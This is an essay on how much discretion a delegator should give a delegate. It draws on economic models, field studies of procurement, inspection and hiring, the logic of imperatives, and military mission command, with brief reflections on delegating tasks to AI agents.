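Most tasks involve more than one number. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, Kleiner (2025) notes that economists assume a single dimension to keep the mathematics manageable, and he extends the model to actions with any number of dimensions. He finds conditions under which the delegator should still let the delegate choose freely within one connected region without holes or dents. These conditions closely resemble those for an interval on a line.

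When a delegate makes several similar decisions, a limit on the total can be much better than a limit on each. Suppose the assistant books rooms for ten separate trips, knows the right price for all ten before booking, and has a bias of 20 euros on each. If the manager caps the total at 1,500 euros, the assistant can't overspend on every trip, and the best use of the money is to spend more on the trips that need it. The manager's expected loss is at most 1/120, or about 0.008, per trip, compared with 0.029 if she caps each room at 180 euros. Kleiner cites a proof by Frankel (2016) that, as the number of independent decisions grows, such a limit brings the delegator close to the result she would get if she knew all the facts herself.

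A price cap is less reliable when the assistant can vary other things. An assistant limited to 180 euros could choose a hotel an hour from the meeting for their own comfort, which would add to the team's travelling time instead of its expenses. The manager would have to foresee that to limit it, and a task such as "Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night" allows many plans that differ in ways she hasn't thought of.

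Aghion and Tirole assume that neither party can describe the possible projects in advance, so the delegator can allocate only the right to decide. That fits an unfamiliar task better than Holmström's model does, but it leaves the manager with a cruder choice between deciding herself and letting the assistant decide. She can estimate how far the assistant's aims differ from hers and how much the assistant is likely to learn that she doesn't know, but she can't set a cap because she has no scale to measure the options on.

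## What discretion has been worth in organisations

In the economists' model, discretion benefits the delegator when the delegate knows much that the delegator does not and wants nearly the same thing. Managers can rarely measure either of these, but researchers can compare employees who have more discretion with those who have less. Economists have done this for purchasing officers in Pakistan, civil servants in Nigeria, pollution inspectors in India and recruiters at 15 companies. In the three government settings, discretion improved results or was associated with better ones. At the companies, the recruiters who used their discretion most made worse hires.

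### When the alternative is someone else's approval

Government offices in Punjab, a province of Pakistan, buy everyday goods such as paper and printer toner through procurement officers. An officer knows the local suppliers and can choose how long to look for a good price. The government can't see how hard the officer looks, and the officer might prefer to save effort or take a kickback. An auditor from the Accountant General's office therefore has to approve purchases before payment, and can keep asking for documents until satisfied.

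For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to test changes to this arrangement. They randomly assigned 600 officers in 26 districts to receive more autonomy, performance pay, both or neither. Officers with more autonomy could make some purchases in cash without prior approval, and their auditors could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Performance pay rewarded officers for getting value for money.

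Autonomy alone lowered the prices offices paid for goods by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except where the auditor did not cause delays.

The account based on bias and information predicts part of this. The officers knew more about prices than the auditors did, and the officers' self-interest cost the government less than the approvals did. But Holmström's model has only two parties, so a decision that the delegate doesn't make stays with the delegator. In Punjab it went to an auditor, who gained nothing when an office found a bargain and could be blamed for approving a bad purchase. Autonomy was worth most where the auditor was the bigger obstacle. This would also explain the weak effect of performance pay, since a bonus gives an officer little reason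 to look for a low price if the auditor may hold up the purchase for months.

The experiment assigned autonomy at random, so differences between the officers are unlikely to explain the 9%. But it measured only people who already had the job. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary for general readers, accepts that greater autonomy might attract dishonest officers in the long run. It adds that supervision might improve, because a monitoring job with less power over purchases would appeal to different applicants. It suggests combining autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase, which can still catch theft without delaying supplies.

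Evidence from Nigeria supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because nobody assigned autonomy at random. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) uses independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects and a survey of management in the 63 civil service organisations responsible for them. *Managing bureaucrats*, an article from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, describes the projects as mostly construction, such as roads and buildings. Of the projects, 38% never started and only 31% were complete.

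The World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in civil servants' autonomy, a typical difference between organisations, was associated with 14% more project completion. The same increase in performance-based management was associated with 12% less completion. Satisfactory quality was also associated with more autonomy and less performance-based management. An earlier version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* put the figure for autonomy at 18%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

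A civil servant running a road project presumably knows more than the head of the organisation about the site, the contractor and the reasons for delays, but may also be idle or corrupt. Rasul and Rogger did not measure the knowledge or the conflict of interest separately. Their result is consistent with civil servants having a large advantage in knowledge and a modest conflict of interest, but it would also appear if managers gave more autonomy to their best staff or on their easiest projects. The World Bank article also raises this problem.

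The result for performance-based management is harder to explain with bias alone, since closer monitoring should limit the damage a biased delegate can do. One possible explanation comes from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which employees have less reason to gather information if they expect a superior to overrule them. Another is that organisations monitor more closely when their projects are already failing.

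Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, carried out a similar study in Ghana. They concluded that stronger incentives and monitoring may backfire in some organisations, and that greater autonomy may help in some spheres even where the state is weak. According to a policy brief from IGC (2017), the two studies measured output and management in importantly different ways, though the measures were meant to capture the same things. Their effect sizes are therefore hard to compare, but their agreement makes it less likely that the Nigerian result came from the way that study scored projects. It doesn't establish that autonomy improves performance, because managers in Ghana may also give the most freedom to their best people.

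### When the alternative is a lottery

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates factories in an industrial state in western India, can inspect a plant, warn it or order it to close. The rules prescribe how often the Board should inspect plants, but about 40% of the plants in one study received fewer inspections than prescribed in the year before the study began. Officials choose which plants to visit using whatever signs of pollution they have. They could also use this discretion to spare a friend or collect a bribe, which is the usual argument for taking it away.

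Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the effect of extra inspections when officials did not choose the targets. From August 2009, they doubled the inspection rate at 480 plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and left another 480 plants under the usual system. The officials who decided on penalties were not told which group a report came from.

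Compliance rose only slightly. In the final survey, about 60% of pollution readings were within the limit at plants that received neither extra inspections nor a reminder letter. Duflo and colleagues estimate in a supplementary analysis that extra inspections alone added 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose for themselves. The Board took no action after an estimated 80% of violations of up to twice the limit, and after about 70% of those more than five times the limit. Visiting an ordinary plant more often was therefore unlikely to frighten its owner.

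The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how plants were chosen. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and targets its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. They estimate that half of the plants receive less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

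The threefold difference comes from a model fitted to an experiment, and is less direct evidence than the 9% fall in prices in Punjab. The model also assumes that the regulator wants to reduce pollution, so it can be used to estimate what the officials' information was worth, but not to test whether some of them protected their friends. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Using this limited information was still much better than a lottery, which uses no information.

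Kang and Silveira came closer to measuring bias in a study of water pollution in California. They used a period when enforcement became stricter to estimate why regulators punished similar violations differently. Most of the variation came from differences in polluters' compliance costs, and less came from the regulators' own preferences. They found that stopping regulators from adjusting punishments to these differences would raise the cost of enforcement and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm. This finding also relies on a model, but it supports the explanation that regulators used their discretion to act on knowledge.

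Vehicle inspectors are a counterexample. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the distribution of emissions results drops abruptly at the legal threshold, as it would if inspectors passed cars that should have narrowly failed. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. An inspector may know exactly how much a car pollutes and still prefer to please the motorist, who could go elsewhere next year. In the terms of Holmström's model, the inspectors were very well informed but had a large bias.

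### When the alternative is a good test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied recruiters whose employers had introduced a job test but let them ignore the result. The 15 companies were hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. They badly wanted people who would stay, because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm scored each of them green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The algorithm was based on how past workers' answers had related to their performance in the job.

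A recruiter knows some things that the test does not, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. But recruiters may also favour people who share their interests, or place too much faith in their own impressions. Hoffman and colleagues model a recruiter who values an applicant at

(1 − k) × value to the company + k × personal appeal

where k runs from 0 for an unbiased recruiter to 1 for one who ignores the company's interests. Here k includes honest misjudgement as well as favouritism, which the model with a known bias keeps apart. Both a well-informed recruiter and a biased one will overrule the test often. The difference should appear in the results, since exceptions based on good information produce better hires and exceptions based on bias produce worse ones.

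To avoid penalising recruiters for a poor set of applicants, Hoffman and colleagues divided the number of exceptions by the highest number possible. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two places, and the recruiter hires one green and one yellow. The other four green applicants lose out to the yellow one, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring both red applicants would have produced the maximum of 16, so the exception rate is 4/16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%.

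A comparison of workplaces that introduced the test at different times implies that it lengthened the average job by about 25%. In 2008, Autor and Scarborough had found a smaller gain, 12%, from a job test in retail. But recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed for 6 to 7% less time. The test also helped less at workplaces that overruled it more, lengthening jobs by about a quarter where the exception rate was average but by only about 9% where it was one standard deviation higher.

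Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month but who started work later. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer than the yellow one, although this estimate is imprecise. Applicants passed over for a red one stayed longer than the red one, by 14% if they were green and 12% if they were yellow. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign there that exceptions made up for shorter stays by bringing in more productive workers.

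This is the pattern the account predicts when bias or error outweighs private information. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody randomly assigned recruiters to overrule the test more or less often. The data also don't include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment and the mix of applicants, and found similar results in groups with at least as many green applicants as places, where such refusals are less likely to explain the hiring of a yellow applicant.

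They compare recruiters who overrule the test often with those who do so less. The comparison gives a company good reason to look at its most frequent overrulers, but doesn't prove that a ban would be better than occasional exceptions. They cite Frankel (2017), who showed theoretically that limiting the number of exceptions can be the best policy. They also warn that a ban might demoralise managers, and that private judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs. They cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals contributed information that CVs and other quantitative measures missed.

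### Why the results differ

The four studies disagree less than they seem to, because employees who lose discretion lose it to different things.

| Study | Alternative to the delegate's judgement | What chance decided | Evidence about discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues, Punjab | An auditor's approval | Which officers gained autonomy | Experimental effect |
| Rasul and Rogger, Nigeria | Less autonomy, in forms that vary by organisation | Nothing | Correlation between organisations |
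| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat | A random choice of plants | Which plants received extra inspections | Simulation based on an experiment |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 15 companies | The recommendation of a job test | Nothing | Correlation between recruiters |

The job test was hard to improve on because it drew on the records of many earlier workers, it could not favour friends among the applicants, and the task was narrow enough for a questionnaire to predict much of what mattered. The Gujarat lottery was also impartial but used no information about pollution. In Punjab, the auditors knew less about prices than the officers did and had their own reasons for delay. The value of taking a decision away from a biased delegate therefore depends on how well informed and how biased the replacement is. A company with no reliable test would learn little from the hiring study about whether to restrict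 its recruiters.

The studies also started from different levels of discretion. Procurement officers in Punjab worked under heavy control, and the experiment loosened it somewhat. Recruiters were completely free to ignore the test, and those who ignored it most often did worst. Both results are compatible with an intermediate level of discretion being best, which the model also implies for a moderate bias. None of the studies tested enough levels to find the best one.

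### Delegates who are not employees

Employees' careers, salaries and colleagues affect how they use discretion. Procurement officers in Punjab could spend their time on other duties if buying seemed pointless, so part of the gain from autonomy may have come from giving them a reason to try. An outside contractor on a fixed fee has a different incentive, because it profits from saving time. An AI agent has no salary or promotion, and may search just as hard whether or not it has the final decision. The studies can't show how much of the benefit would remain for a delegate whose effort doesn't depend on its authority.

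These studies also measured small changes in discretion while many other limits stayed in place. An officer in Punjab who could buy toner without prior approval was still subject to criminal law, could still lose the job, and knew without being told that buying from a cousin at twice the market price was wrong. The 9% saving is the value of removing one control while those limits remained, so it is a poor guide to the value of giving the same freedom to a delegate that might lack that knowledge or have nothing to lose.

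Averages across employees may also mislead when applied to AI. The hiring study covered 445 recruiters with different habits, so a company could restrict the worst and leave the others alone. If a company used copies of one AI system at every workplace, the copies might all make the same mistake about the same applicants, and the company would have no better recruiters to compare them with.

The job test was itself software, and it often predicted better than the people who overruled it. However, it only used a fixed questionnaire to give each applicant one of three colour ratings, for jobs in which the companies could later count how many days each person stayed. Its success supports relying on a well-tested prediction in a repetitive task, but provides little evidence about whether to let software choose its own plan in an unfamiliar task, where nobody has yet recorded which plans turned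 out well.

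## Asking for an action, a result, or a result by permitted means

The government of Punjab gave its procurement officers more freedom by changing the rules on approvals, but a manager can usually give a delegate more freedom only through the wording of her request. She can ask for an action ("Book the eight o'clock train"), for a result ("Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night"), or for a result with conditions on the means ("Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night, but not by road"). Logicians who study commands have worked out what each form requires of the delegate and what the delegator is responsible for afterwards.

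### Two kinds of responsibility

Norman and Reed write their two operators, one for actions and one for results, as T and S:

- T(x, α) means that x is responsible for the performance of the action α. "Book the eight o'clock train" asks the assistant to make T(assistant, book the train) true.
- S(x, A) means that x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A. "Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night" asks the assistant to make S(assistant, the team is in Lisbon by Tuesday night) true.

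Both operators describe success, so S(x, A) is true only if A is true. Neither specifies who does the work, so the assistant can satisfy a request to book the train by having a travel agent book it.

Sometimes the delegator cares who does the task. In one of Norman and Reed's examples, someone delegates a report to the best writer in the team and doesn't want the writer to pass it on. Forbidding a single action of "delegating" wouldn't work, because people delegate through orders, requests and hints. Instead, the delegator adds the condition that the writer must not make anyone else responsible for the report. The writer doesn't breach this condition if a colleague writes the report unprompted. A delegator can also require the task to be passed on, as when a customer tells a builder to find someone who can do the plastering properly.

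Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, add that an order may specify both a state of affairs and the action that is to bring it about. Desirable and undesirable actions may lead to the same state, and people do some things, such as walking in the sunshine, for their own sake. A model can easily leave out what matters about the action itself. Barker's *Imperatives Denote Actions* represents an action by a picture of the world before it and another of the world after it. If those pictures show only where the six travellers are, a comfortable flight and a night in a minibus count as the same action. Bench-Capon and Atkinson therefore let an action count for or against a person's values directly, as well as through the state it produces.

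### Meeting a request on purpose

In his 1987 book *Imperatives*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin explained what it takes to carry out a request that will occupy someone for days. Reed and Norman (2007) turned his account into a formal logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Hamblin's Action-State Semantics*.

1. A strategy gives the delegate something to do at every later moment, for every way events might have gone up to then.
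2. A strategy is a strategy for request i if i comes true in every possible world in which the delegate follows it.
3. Nobody plans in such detail, so the delegate keeps a partial strategy, which is a set of strategies for i with the choice between them still open.
4. The delegate satisfies i wholeheartedly if, at every moment after the request, it has a partial strategy for i and does something which that partial strategy allows.

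Hamblin distinguishes wholehearted satisfaction of a request from extensional satisfaction, in which the request merely comes true. Suppose the assistant forgets to arrange the team's trip to Lisbon, but a colleague in sales who is going there happens to book the whole team on her trip. The team arrives on time, but Hamblin would not call the request wholeheartedly satisfied, because he excludes results that "only came about by accident" or would have come about anyway. A manager who looks only at the result will trust the assistant with the next trip, when there may be no colleague to book the team.

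The definition is too strict. Fog and a rail strike on the same day could defeat every plan for reaching Lisbon, so no strategy works in every possible world, and nobody could satisfy the request wholeheartedly. Hamblin himself noticed that people say "He did everything he could" of someone whose attempt failed. It seems better to require only that a strategy be likely enough to succeed. But then the delegate has to decide how likely is enough, since few requesters say.

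### Counting the plans

Suppose the assistant can send the team by plane, train, coach or hired minibus, at any of three times on Tuesday, and book either a hotel near the meeting or a cheaper one farther out. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 plans. The prices below are invented and cover one person's travel and one night's stay.

| Travel | Leaves on Tuesday | Reaches Lisbon | Cost with the near hotel | Cost with the far hotel |
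|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 08:00 | 11:00 | €270 | €220 |
| Plane | 14:00 | 17:00 | €310 | €260 |
| Plane | 20:00 | 23:00 | €240 | €190 |
| Train | 08:00 | 17:00 | €210 | €160 |
| Train | 14:00 | 23:00 | €210 | €160 |
| Train | 20:00 | 05:00 Wednesday | €210 | €160 |
| Coach | 08:00 | 16:00 | €190 | €140 |
| Coach | 14:00 | 22:00 | €190 | €140 |
| Coach | 20:00 | 04:00 Wednesday | €190 | €140 |
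| Minibus | 08:00 | 14:00 | €195 | €145 |
| Minibus | 14:00 | 20:00 | €195 | €145 |
| Minibus | 20:00 | 02:00 Wednesday | €195 | €145 |

All 24 plans get the team to a meeting at nine on Wednesday. The manager can add conditions, which Norman and Reed call guards. They say a guard might cover means, timescale or groups.

| The manager's request | Plans left |
|---|---|
| "Make sure we are there on time." | 24 |
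| "... and in Lisbon by midnight on Tuesday." | 18 |
| "... for no more than 200 euros a head." | 11 |
| "... and not by road." | 3 |
| "... and in Lisbon by six on Tuesday evening." | 1 |

The midnight deadline removes six plans, the three overnight journeys by land with either hotel. The price limit then removes five of the six plans that use a plane and two of the four remaining plans that use a train. The ban on road travel removes eight more, leaving the evening flight and the two earlier trains, all with the far hotel. The earlier deadline leaves only the morning train. A guard can exclude as little as one plan, so the manager could have left any number of plans from 24 down to 1.

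How much freedom a guard removes depends on the guards already in place. The ban on road travel would remove half of the original 24 plans, but by the time the manager adds it, only 11 plans are left, and it removes eight of them. A ban on the near hotel would also remove half of the 24, but it would remove none of the remaining three. If she instead required the near hotel at that point, no plan would be left. Each of her conditions is reasonable on its own, and without the table she might not notice that no plan meets them all.

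Some guards apply only in certain cases. The philosopher Kit Fine observes in *Compliance and Command III* that people often make a command depend on the circumstances or on what else the agent has done. The guard "If you fly, use the near hotel" removes only three of the 24 plans.

The counts are useful for comparing requests when the same list is used for each, but they have no meaning on their own. If the list also distinguished window seats from aisle seats, every count would be larger, but the assistant would be no freer in any way that mattered.

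Even when a request's guards leave only one plan, the request differs from an order to carry out that plan. If the railway cancels the eight o'clock train, an assistant told to book that train and the far hotel has no further instructions, while one told to get the team to Lisbon within the guards has to look for another plan. If instead the fare for the morning flight fell by 40 euros, that flight with the far hotel would cost 180 euros and meet every guard, so the second assistant would have a choice again.

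But the set of available plans usually shrinks over time. Before the manager adds the six o'clock deadline, the assistant can start Tuesday with three plans. The assistant loses one when the morning train leaves and another when the afternoon train leaves. An assistant who waits for the evening flight has kept a partial strategy all day, but has no other plan if the airline cancels the flight. Buying a nonrefundable train ticket narrows the choice sooner.

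### Who must act, and who must not

A ban can bind the delegate more or less tightly, and Norman and Reed distinguish three forms:

- Forbearance: the assistant must not drive the team to Lisbon.
- Interdiction: the assistant must see to it that nobody drives the team to Lisbon.
- Prohibition: the assistant must see to it that a state of affairs does not hold, for example that the team is not on the road after dark.

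"Don't drive them there" could mean any of these. An assistant who takes it as forbearance may hire a driver, which is probably what the manager wanted to prevent.

A request to a group leaves open who will act. Suppose Alice and John are told that one of them should prepare a presentation, and neither does. If the request means only "Alice is responsible or John is responsible", neither of them has failed to do what it asked. Norman and Reed therefore make each of them responsible for the result that at least one of them prepares it. The same idea covers requests for a minimum number of people. If at least two of three colleagues must attend a meeting, any two are enough, but if one falls ill, the other two must both go.

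### Whether asking for a result permits every means

A longer list of plans for reaching Lisbon would include taking a neighbour's minibus without asking. This plan would produce the result and might not break any of the manager's guards, but it seems wrong to say she has permitted it.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published a puzzle in 1941 that shows the difficulty. One command seems to imply another if nobody can comply with the first without also complying with the second. Anyone who posts a letter complies with "Post this letter or burn it", so "Post this letter" should imply that command. Yet "Post this letter or burn it" sounds like permission to burn the letter.

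In one reply, the philosopher R. M. Hare accepts the inference but argues that someone who burns the letter obeys the derived command and still disobeys the original, which remains in force. This protects a delegator who named the action she wanted. It helps less if she asked for a result, because an assistant who takes the neighbour's minibus has disobeyed nothing she said.

Aloni and Ciardelli, in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, reject the inference, because they think a command can offer options as well as set conditions for compliance. They treat its meaning as a constraint on an option set, the set of courses of conduct open to the person who receives it. The set must satisfy two requirements:

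- Every option in the set complies with the command.
- For each alternative that the command presents, the set contains at least one option that takes that alternative without the others.

"Post this letter" doesn't imply "Post this letter or burn it", because only the second instruction includes burning the letter as an option.

They support this with an example from Frank Veltman. One doctor tells a patient to drink milk or apple juice, and another says not to drink milk. The patient could comply with both by drinking apple juice, yet the doctors plainly disagree, probably because the first offered milk as an option and the second ruled it out.

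The example gives a test for the Lisbon requests. A manager who says "Take the plane or the train" and later "Don't fly" has changed her mind, but if she had first said "Get the team to Lisbon", "Don't fly" would only add a restriction. Treated as a simple command, "Get the team to Lisbon" presents a single alternative, so every option must end with the team in Lisbon, but no particular means has to be among the options. Aloni and Ciardelli suggest that "any" introduces an option for each member of a wide range, so a manager who adds "by any means" has offered much more than one who leaves the means out.

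Fine's *Compliance and Command I* (2018) defines the meaning of a command by the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. Compliance is exact, so an action that complies contains nothing irrelevant to the command. Burning a letter complies with "Post this letter or burn it" but not with "Post this letter", so the two commands differ in meaning even though anyone who posts the letter obeys both. This suggests a stricter test of what follows from a command, in which each way of complying with the new command must be part of some way of complying with the old one. "Post this letter or burn it" does not follow from "Post this letter" on this test, because burning the letter is not part of posting it.

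Exactness also limits what a delegate can justify by pointing to the request. If the assistant books the train and moves everyone to first class, the upgrade isn't part of getting the team to Lisbon, so it needs another justification. But exactness doesn't rule out taking the neighbour's minibus, because that is how the team gets there in that plan.

A better reason for ruling it out is lack of authority. In *Delegation as a communicative act*, Longin and Nguyen argue that a person who delegates an action also grants permission to do it, and must have the power to grant that permission. A car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car thereby allows the mechanic to work on it, which only the owner could allow. They also require that the action was forbidden beforehand. That is too strong for most office work, since nobody forbids an assistant to look up trains, but the condition about authority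 seems right. The manager can permit the use of the company's card, but not of a minibus that belongs to someone else, however she words the request.

That leaves plans she could permit but has not mentioned, such as the overnight coach. Her request for a result does not rule out the coach, so the assistant has to either ask her or judge whether she would accept it.

### What the delegator answers for

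Norman and Reed hold that a delegator remains responsible for what she has done through someone else. They take the principle from the logician Brian Chellas, who based it on a legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se* (roughly, whoever acts through another acts themselves). It gives them two axioms:

S(x, T(y, α)) → T(x, α)

S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A)

If the manager is responsible for the assistant being responsible for booking the train, she is also responsible for the booking. The assistant is responsible too, because S(x, T(y, α)) can be true only if T(y, α) is. Delegation therefore makes another person responsible while the delegator remains responsible. If the assistant passes the booking to a travel agent, all three are responsible for it.

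The axioms apply once the assistant has wholeheartedly satisfied the request. If a colleague books the trip by chance, the manager's request played no part in the booking, and under the logic the manager is not responsible for it.

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff cannot accept this treatment of delegation. In their theory of agency, every combination of choices that different people could make leaves at least one possible future, so nothing the manager chooses can guarantee what the assistant chooses. Chellas showed that S(x, S(y, A)) is then false whenever x and y are different people. This makes the axiom useless rather than false, since it never has a case to apply to. Belnap and Perloff are right that a request rarely guarantees anything, but a manager can be responsible for a booking without having guaranteed it. This weaker sense of responsibility is the one that matters when people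 work out who should have done what.

Suppose the manager says only "Make sure we are there on time", and the assistant chooses the minibus that arrives at two in the morning. The axiom for results makes the manager responsible for the team's arrival, but it doesn't cover the minibus because she didn't mention it. Norman and Reed deliberately leave out any general link between actions and their consequences, because they hold that what causes what depends on facts about the world that a logic of delegation should not contain.

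They do consider a case in which someone makes another person's act possible. A mental health consultant releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. Suppose the murder was possible if and only if the patient was at home. With F for "at some point in a possible future", the consultant is then responsible for its being possible that the patient is responsible for the murder, or S(x, F S(y, A)). Norman and Reed compare two conclusions:

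- S(x, F A): the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the murder.
- F S(x, A): it is possible that the consultant will be responsible for the murder itself.

They accept the weaker conclusion, S(x, F A), and argue that legal systems don't generally treat the stronger one as valid. The weaker conclusion fits a charge of negligence, but whether the consultant is to blame depends on what the consultant knew about the danger. The derivation holds whether or not the consultant had any idea that the patient was violent, so deciding blame requires evidence from outside the logic.

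Failing to forbid something is weaker still. Norman and Reed imagine a girl who decides not to take responsibility for stopping people from throwing mud pies at her. If someone throws one, she isn't responsible for the throw, provided she did nothing else to encourage it. Likewise, a manager isn't responsible for an overnight drive just because she didn't forbid it. The case for holding her responsible is stronger if she knew what minibuses cost and set a price limit that only an overnight drive could meet.

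## Adding a purpose and limits to an open task

A manager who asks for a result can forbid the plans she dislikes, but she won't think of all of them. If she also explains why she wants the result, her assistant can judge the remaining plans by that purpose. Armies have given orders this way since the nineteenth century, and researchers are now working out how to give AI agents both a purpose and limits.

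### Orders that leave out the method

In a mission-type order, a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The German name for this style of command is *Auftragstaktik*, and English-speaking armies call it mission command. The historian David Stahel explains in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* that *Auftrag* covers both the purpose and the objective, while *Taktik* here refers to the subordinate's freedom to decide how to carry out the order.

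The commander usually also states which forces are available and any essential constraints, such as a deadline or a boundary. For example, a commander might give a company two extra guns and order it to hold a bridge until six in the evening so that the rest of the brigade can cross the river. The commander doesn't specify where to place the guns or when to counterattack. If the enemy then destroys the bridge, the company can no longer meet its objective, but its commander knows the purpose and can look for another crossing.

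*How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018) quotes instructions from Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff. Moltke advised commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and not to plan beyond the situation they could foresee. The higher the commander, the shorter and more general the order should be, and each level below adds the detail it needs. He reasoned that situations change quickly in war, so detailed orders given far in advance seldom work out. Castelfranchi and Falcone later made much the same argument about software agents.

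Stahel traces the idea to a Prussian royal order of 1858, which warned that superiors who intervened too early would stop subordinates from learning to act independently. New rifles soon made the battlefield deadlier and forced troops out of dense columns, which made independent junior officers more useful. Opponents feared that officers who each chose their own method could not coordinate an attack, and wanted binding standard procedures. The army's manual of 1888 favored independence, but the argument continued into the next century.

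A later Israeli campaign showed that the opponents' fear was reasonable. In the Sinai in 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a target, a line of advance, a fixed number of men and vehicles, and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal. They had so much independence that one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the lack of strong control. When several delegates work towards one result, they also need to know when to help or consult one another.

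The US Navy uses another arrangement, called command by negation. A ship's captain chooses a plan, reports it to the superior officer with the words "unless otherwise directed", and goes ahead if the superior does not object. A mission order gives the subordinate permission before there is a plan, but under command by negation the superior hears about each plan and can stop it. The practice spread in the 1980s, when new sensors and satellites began to supply more information than one commander could handle.

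An assistant could do the same by writing to the manager, "At noon I'll book the morning train unless you object." The manager then doesn't have to approve every booking, but she must read the message before noon, because the assistant can't tell whether her silence means consent. Frequent reports may also tempt her to interfere in details again.

### How far German officers practised it

Historians dispute how often German commanders gave their subordinates this freedom. Stahel relies on a study by Marco Sigg, who compared the doctrine with practice from 1869 to 1945. In three Second World War divisions that Sigg examined, junior commanders seldom acted without consulting a superior. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5%. Better radios and senior officers who led from the front had made independent action less necessary. But these divisions were mostly defending positions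 on the Eastern Front, so they may not be typical of troops in a rapid advance.

Sigg found that more senior commanders, by contrast, insisted on their independence even when their plans contradicted their orders, partly out of ambition and rivalry. Stahel adds that some high-ranking officers pursued their own plans while claiming to follow an order "to destroy the enemy".

In Task & Purpose's *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, the historian Jonathan Boff argues that in the First World War, mission command may have worked for German platoons and companies but was a fiction from divisions upwards. Supreme headquarters swung between neglecting its generals and controlling them in detail, and came close to mission command only for a few months from August 1916. By 1918, its leading general was telling front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank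 batteries. Because the army claimed to practise mission command when it did not, officers were never sure how far their authority went, and Boff thinks this made their decisions worse.

The dispute is hard to settle because, as Sigg observed, exceeding one's authority is hard to distinguish from acting independently in the spirit of an order. Historians who agree on what a general did can still classify it differently. This leaves it unclear how much the German army used mission-type orders, so its victories are weak evidence that such orders work.

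The officers who used "destroy the enemy" as an excuse do show how a stated purpose can fail, since almost any attack serves that purpose and it rules out very little. A manager would make the same mistake if she told the assistant that the Lisbon trip was "to win the client's business", which could justify business-class seats and an expensive dinner. "So that all six can present, well rested, at nine on Wednesday" is more useful because it counts against an overnight minibus and gives the assistant no reason to book the dinner.

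### Whether subordinates act on the purpose

A purpose matters most when the original plan no longer fits. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Shattuck, 2000) tested whether officers could use the purpose in that situation to choose the action their superior would have wanted. The participants were four US Army battalion commanders and four company commanders from each battalion.

1. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into orders for the companies, including a statement of the commander's intent.
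2. The company commanders had another week to write their own orders, and then explained them to the battalion commander.
3. An investigator wrote two reports of imagined events for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next.
4. The battalion commander described what each company commander ought to do, and the company commanders separately described what they would do. The battalion commander then judged whether the answers matched.

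In the 32 comparisons, the battalion commanders accepted 17 answers as matches, or 53%. But in three of these, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right decision by luck. In three others, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the match rate was 11 out of 32, or 34%.

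The lucky answers should not count, for the same reason that Hamblin excluded accidental results. It is less clear that the three different decisions should be excluded, because more than one action can serve a purpose. If they count, the rate is 14 out of 32, or 44%. By any of these counts, the company commanders failed to match their superior's wishes in nearly half the cases or more, even though Shattuck considered the orders clear enough to guide them.

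The experiment was small. Even if all 32 answers were independent, the strict count would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 52%. Shattuck had no comparison group whose orders left out the purpose, so the experiment didn't measure how much the statements of intent helped. It does show that a delegator can't assume a delegate will act on a purpose just because the order states it.

Officers whose answers matched referred to the statement of intent, worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those whose answers didn't match generally did not refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission when an unexpected event nearby had put the larger aim at risk, while others waited for more information or proposed a move they had no time to complete. In some cases, the two commanders understood a technical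 term such as "delay" differently.

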